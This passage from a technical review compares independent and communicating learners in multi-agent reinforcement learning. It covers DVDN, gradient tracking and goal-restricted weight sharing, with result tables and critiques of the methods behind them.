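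| Foraging, hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Adversary | 9.26 | 10.05 | 8.66 | 8.82 |
| Spread | −135.81 | −137.44 | −131.62 | −144.05 |
| Tag | 23.00 | 31.41 | 15.99 | 18.33 |
| Arctic transport | −43.51 | −37.56 | −49.50 | −30.93 |
| Material transport | 12.81 | 18.07 | 17.32 | 21.82 |
| Predators capture prey | 130.72 | 133.02 | 124.36 | 125.10 |
| Warehouse | 21.99 | 28.74 | 29.54 | 23.65 |

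(The central method in this table has separate weights for each agent. Scores in adversary, spread and tag aren't comparable with those for DNA-MARL, because the rewards differ.)

In foraging, sharing errors made almost no difference, while adding gradient tracking raised the scores by 0.08 to 0.11 over independent learning. Rewards are rare in this task, so agents benefit when one agent's success also trains the others. The central method also improved there when its agents shared one set of weights, reaching 0.94, 0.79 and 0.56. These results and the DNA-MARL ablation for Q-learning suggest that foraging agents gain mostly by pooling experience through their weights.

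Gradient tracking beat independent learning in six of the ten tasks by average score, though the researchers count five. It did much worse than plain DVDN in tag, Arctic transport and capturing prey. Agents have different jobs in two of these tasks. In Arctic transport, drones guide ground robots over ice and water, and in capturing prey, some robots detect prey while others capture it. Sharing one set of weights might blur those roles, although the central method scored slightly higher in Arctic transport with shared weights (−28.55) than with separate ones. Blurred roles also wouldn't explain the result in tag, where the predators all have the same job. Errors in the tracked gradients are another possible cause, because the agents average only once per update.

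Plain DVDN is a better candidate for the robot tasks, since it scored higher than independent learning in all four, with the largest relative gains in material transport and the warehouse. The agents already had the team's reward, so a change of objective can't explain these results. Tuning might explain some of them, because the researchers tuned both versions of DVDN but used published defaults for the independent learners.

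Plain DVDN also requires much less communication than gradient tracking. It sends one number per time step to each neighbour, whereas gradient tracking also sends two lists, each as long as the network's full set of weights, at every update.

### Sharing with everyone or only with peers

The trials described so far give the whole team a common goal. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests sharing among agents with different goals and compares two ways of limiting it.

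Their agents walk through rooms on a 10 × 10 grid to reach a target. When agents share, each replaces the weights of its actor and critic networks with a mixture of its own and its peers' average:

θ ← (1 − α)θ + α × (average of the peers' θ)

α is a small number. In the first test, agents 1 and 2 had the same target and agent 3 had a different one. The researchers varied whether agents shared with everyone or only with agents that had the same target, and whether they could share at any distance or only within a limited range. These are the average numbers of steps in episodes where the agent reached its target:

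| Sharing rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 243 | 178 | 166 | 196 |
| Anyone, any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 | 205 |
| Anyone within range | 219 | 174 | 171 | 188 |
| Same target, any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 | 131 |
| Same target within range | 171 | 136 | 166 | 158 |

Unrestricted sharing did slightly worse than no sharing. Limiting the range gave a small improvement over learning alone, but sharing only with an agent that had the same target cut the average by a third, so the range limit explains little of the gain. In this task, several agents can occupy the same cell and each agent's position depends only on its own moves, so they are effectively learning in separate copies of the building. The result fits the earlier account of bias.

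Du and colleagues still preferred to limit sharing by both target and range. Agents that shared with same-target peers at any distance learned fastest, but their performance later declined. Those that also had a range limit kept improving over all 2,500 episodes. The researchers call the decline overfitting, but frequent averaging could also explain it, because agents share at every step while in contact. With α = 0.01, two agents that stayed in contact for 100 steps and learned nothing new would close about 87 per cent of the gap between their weights. A range limit reduces the number of exchanges, so it may work like a smaller α. Testing unlimited range with less frequent sharing would distinguish the two explanations.

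Sharing didn't always help agents with the same target. In a second test, agents 3 and 4, another such pair, needed 166 and 87 steps alone but 176 and 101 when they shared within the range limit. The researchers suggest that the weaker agent held the stronger one back, but the weaker one also got slower.

These figures leave out failed episodes, so a method that starts to succeed in difficult episodes can look slower than one that fails in them. Du and colleagues also don't state how many runs they did. Agent 3 has the same average and spread, 166 ± 92, under three rules that leave it with nobody to share with. That would be expected if the researchers reused one sequence of random numbers, so they may have run each rule only once. In a larger test with ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid, agents that shared with same-target peers within range had a success rate 20 per cent higher than independent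 learners. Du and colleagues don't state the number of runs for this test either.

### Tasks where independent learners are hard to beat

Independent learners sometimes do better than the central method that sharing is meant to imitate. In the Q-learning trials of *Networked Agents in the Dark*, they scored 13.61 against 9.64 for central value decomposition in the adversary task, and −92.69 against −94.77 in spread. DNA-MARL scored between the two in both tasks. In Varela and colleagues' trials, independent learners averaged higher than the central method with separate weights in four of the ten tasks.

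One reason is that value decomposition assumes the team's value is the sum of one term per agent. When this assumption is badly wrong, copying the central method more accurately does not help. The DNA-MARL paper gives this explanation for the adversary and spread tasks.

In some tasks, teammates also have little useful information to share. In the DNA-MARL version of spread, an agent's reward is the negative of its distance to the nearest landmark. Its teammates' distances provide almost no information about where it should go, so averaging their targets with its own mainly adds noise.

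The 2021 experiments in which "independent" agents trained a single shared network support the same conclusion. In fully observable tasks from PettingZoo, a standard collection of multi-agent environments, these agents could match specialised multi-agent methods when they were all teammates or all opponents. In a task with both allies and enemies, they learned to do well individually but not to work with their allies. Adding memory helped in cooperative tasks where agents couldn't see everything, which is another reason to give both methods in a comparison the same memory.

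A designer can save work by comparing independent and central learners in a simulator before building any network. If the central learner is clearly better, agents have something to gain from sharing. If it isn't, sharing may still help when the central method is a poor fit. In tag, plain DVDN scored 31.41, compared with 23.00 for independent learners and 18.33 for central value decomposition.

### The trials side by side

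| Trial | What the agents shared | Who did better | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, either hunter can catch the prey | Q-tables or episodes | Sharing early on; equal at the end | More data for the same task |
| Tan, shortest field of view | Sightings of prey | Independent in training; equal in the final test | Partners lost sight of the prey too soon |
| *Networked Agents in the Dark*, critics only | Critic weights | Independent in foraging; sharing slightly ahead elsewhere | Agents with different views still had different targets |
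| *Networked Agents in the Dark*, actor-critic | Targets, critic weights and policy weights | Sharing in all six tasks | Team objective and pooled experience; extra memory in three tasks |
| *Networked Agents in the Dark*, Q-learning | Targets and network weights | Sharing in foraging; independent in adversary and spread; nearly equal in tag | Pooled weights and different settings in foraging; little useful news from teammates in spread |
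| Varela and colleagues, plain DVDN | Temporal-difference errors | Sharing in robot tasks, adversary and tag; nearly equal in foraging | Better account of the team's combined error; possibly better tuning |
| Varela and colleagues, gradient tracking | Errors, network weights and gradients | Sharing in six of ten tasks, including all foraging | Pooled experience where rewards are rare |
| Du and colleagues, sharing with anyone at any distance | Actor and critic weights | Independent, slightly | Mixing agents with different targets |
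| Du and colleagues, same target only, first test | Actor and critic weights | Sharing | More data for the same target |
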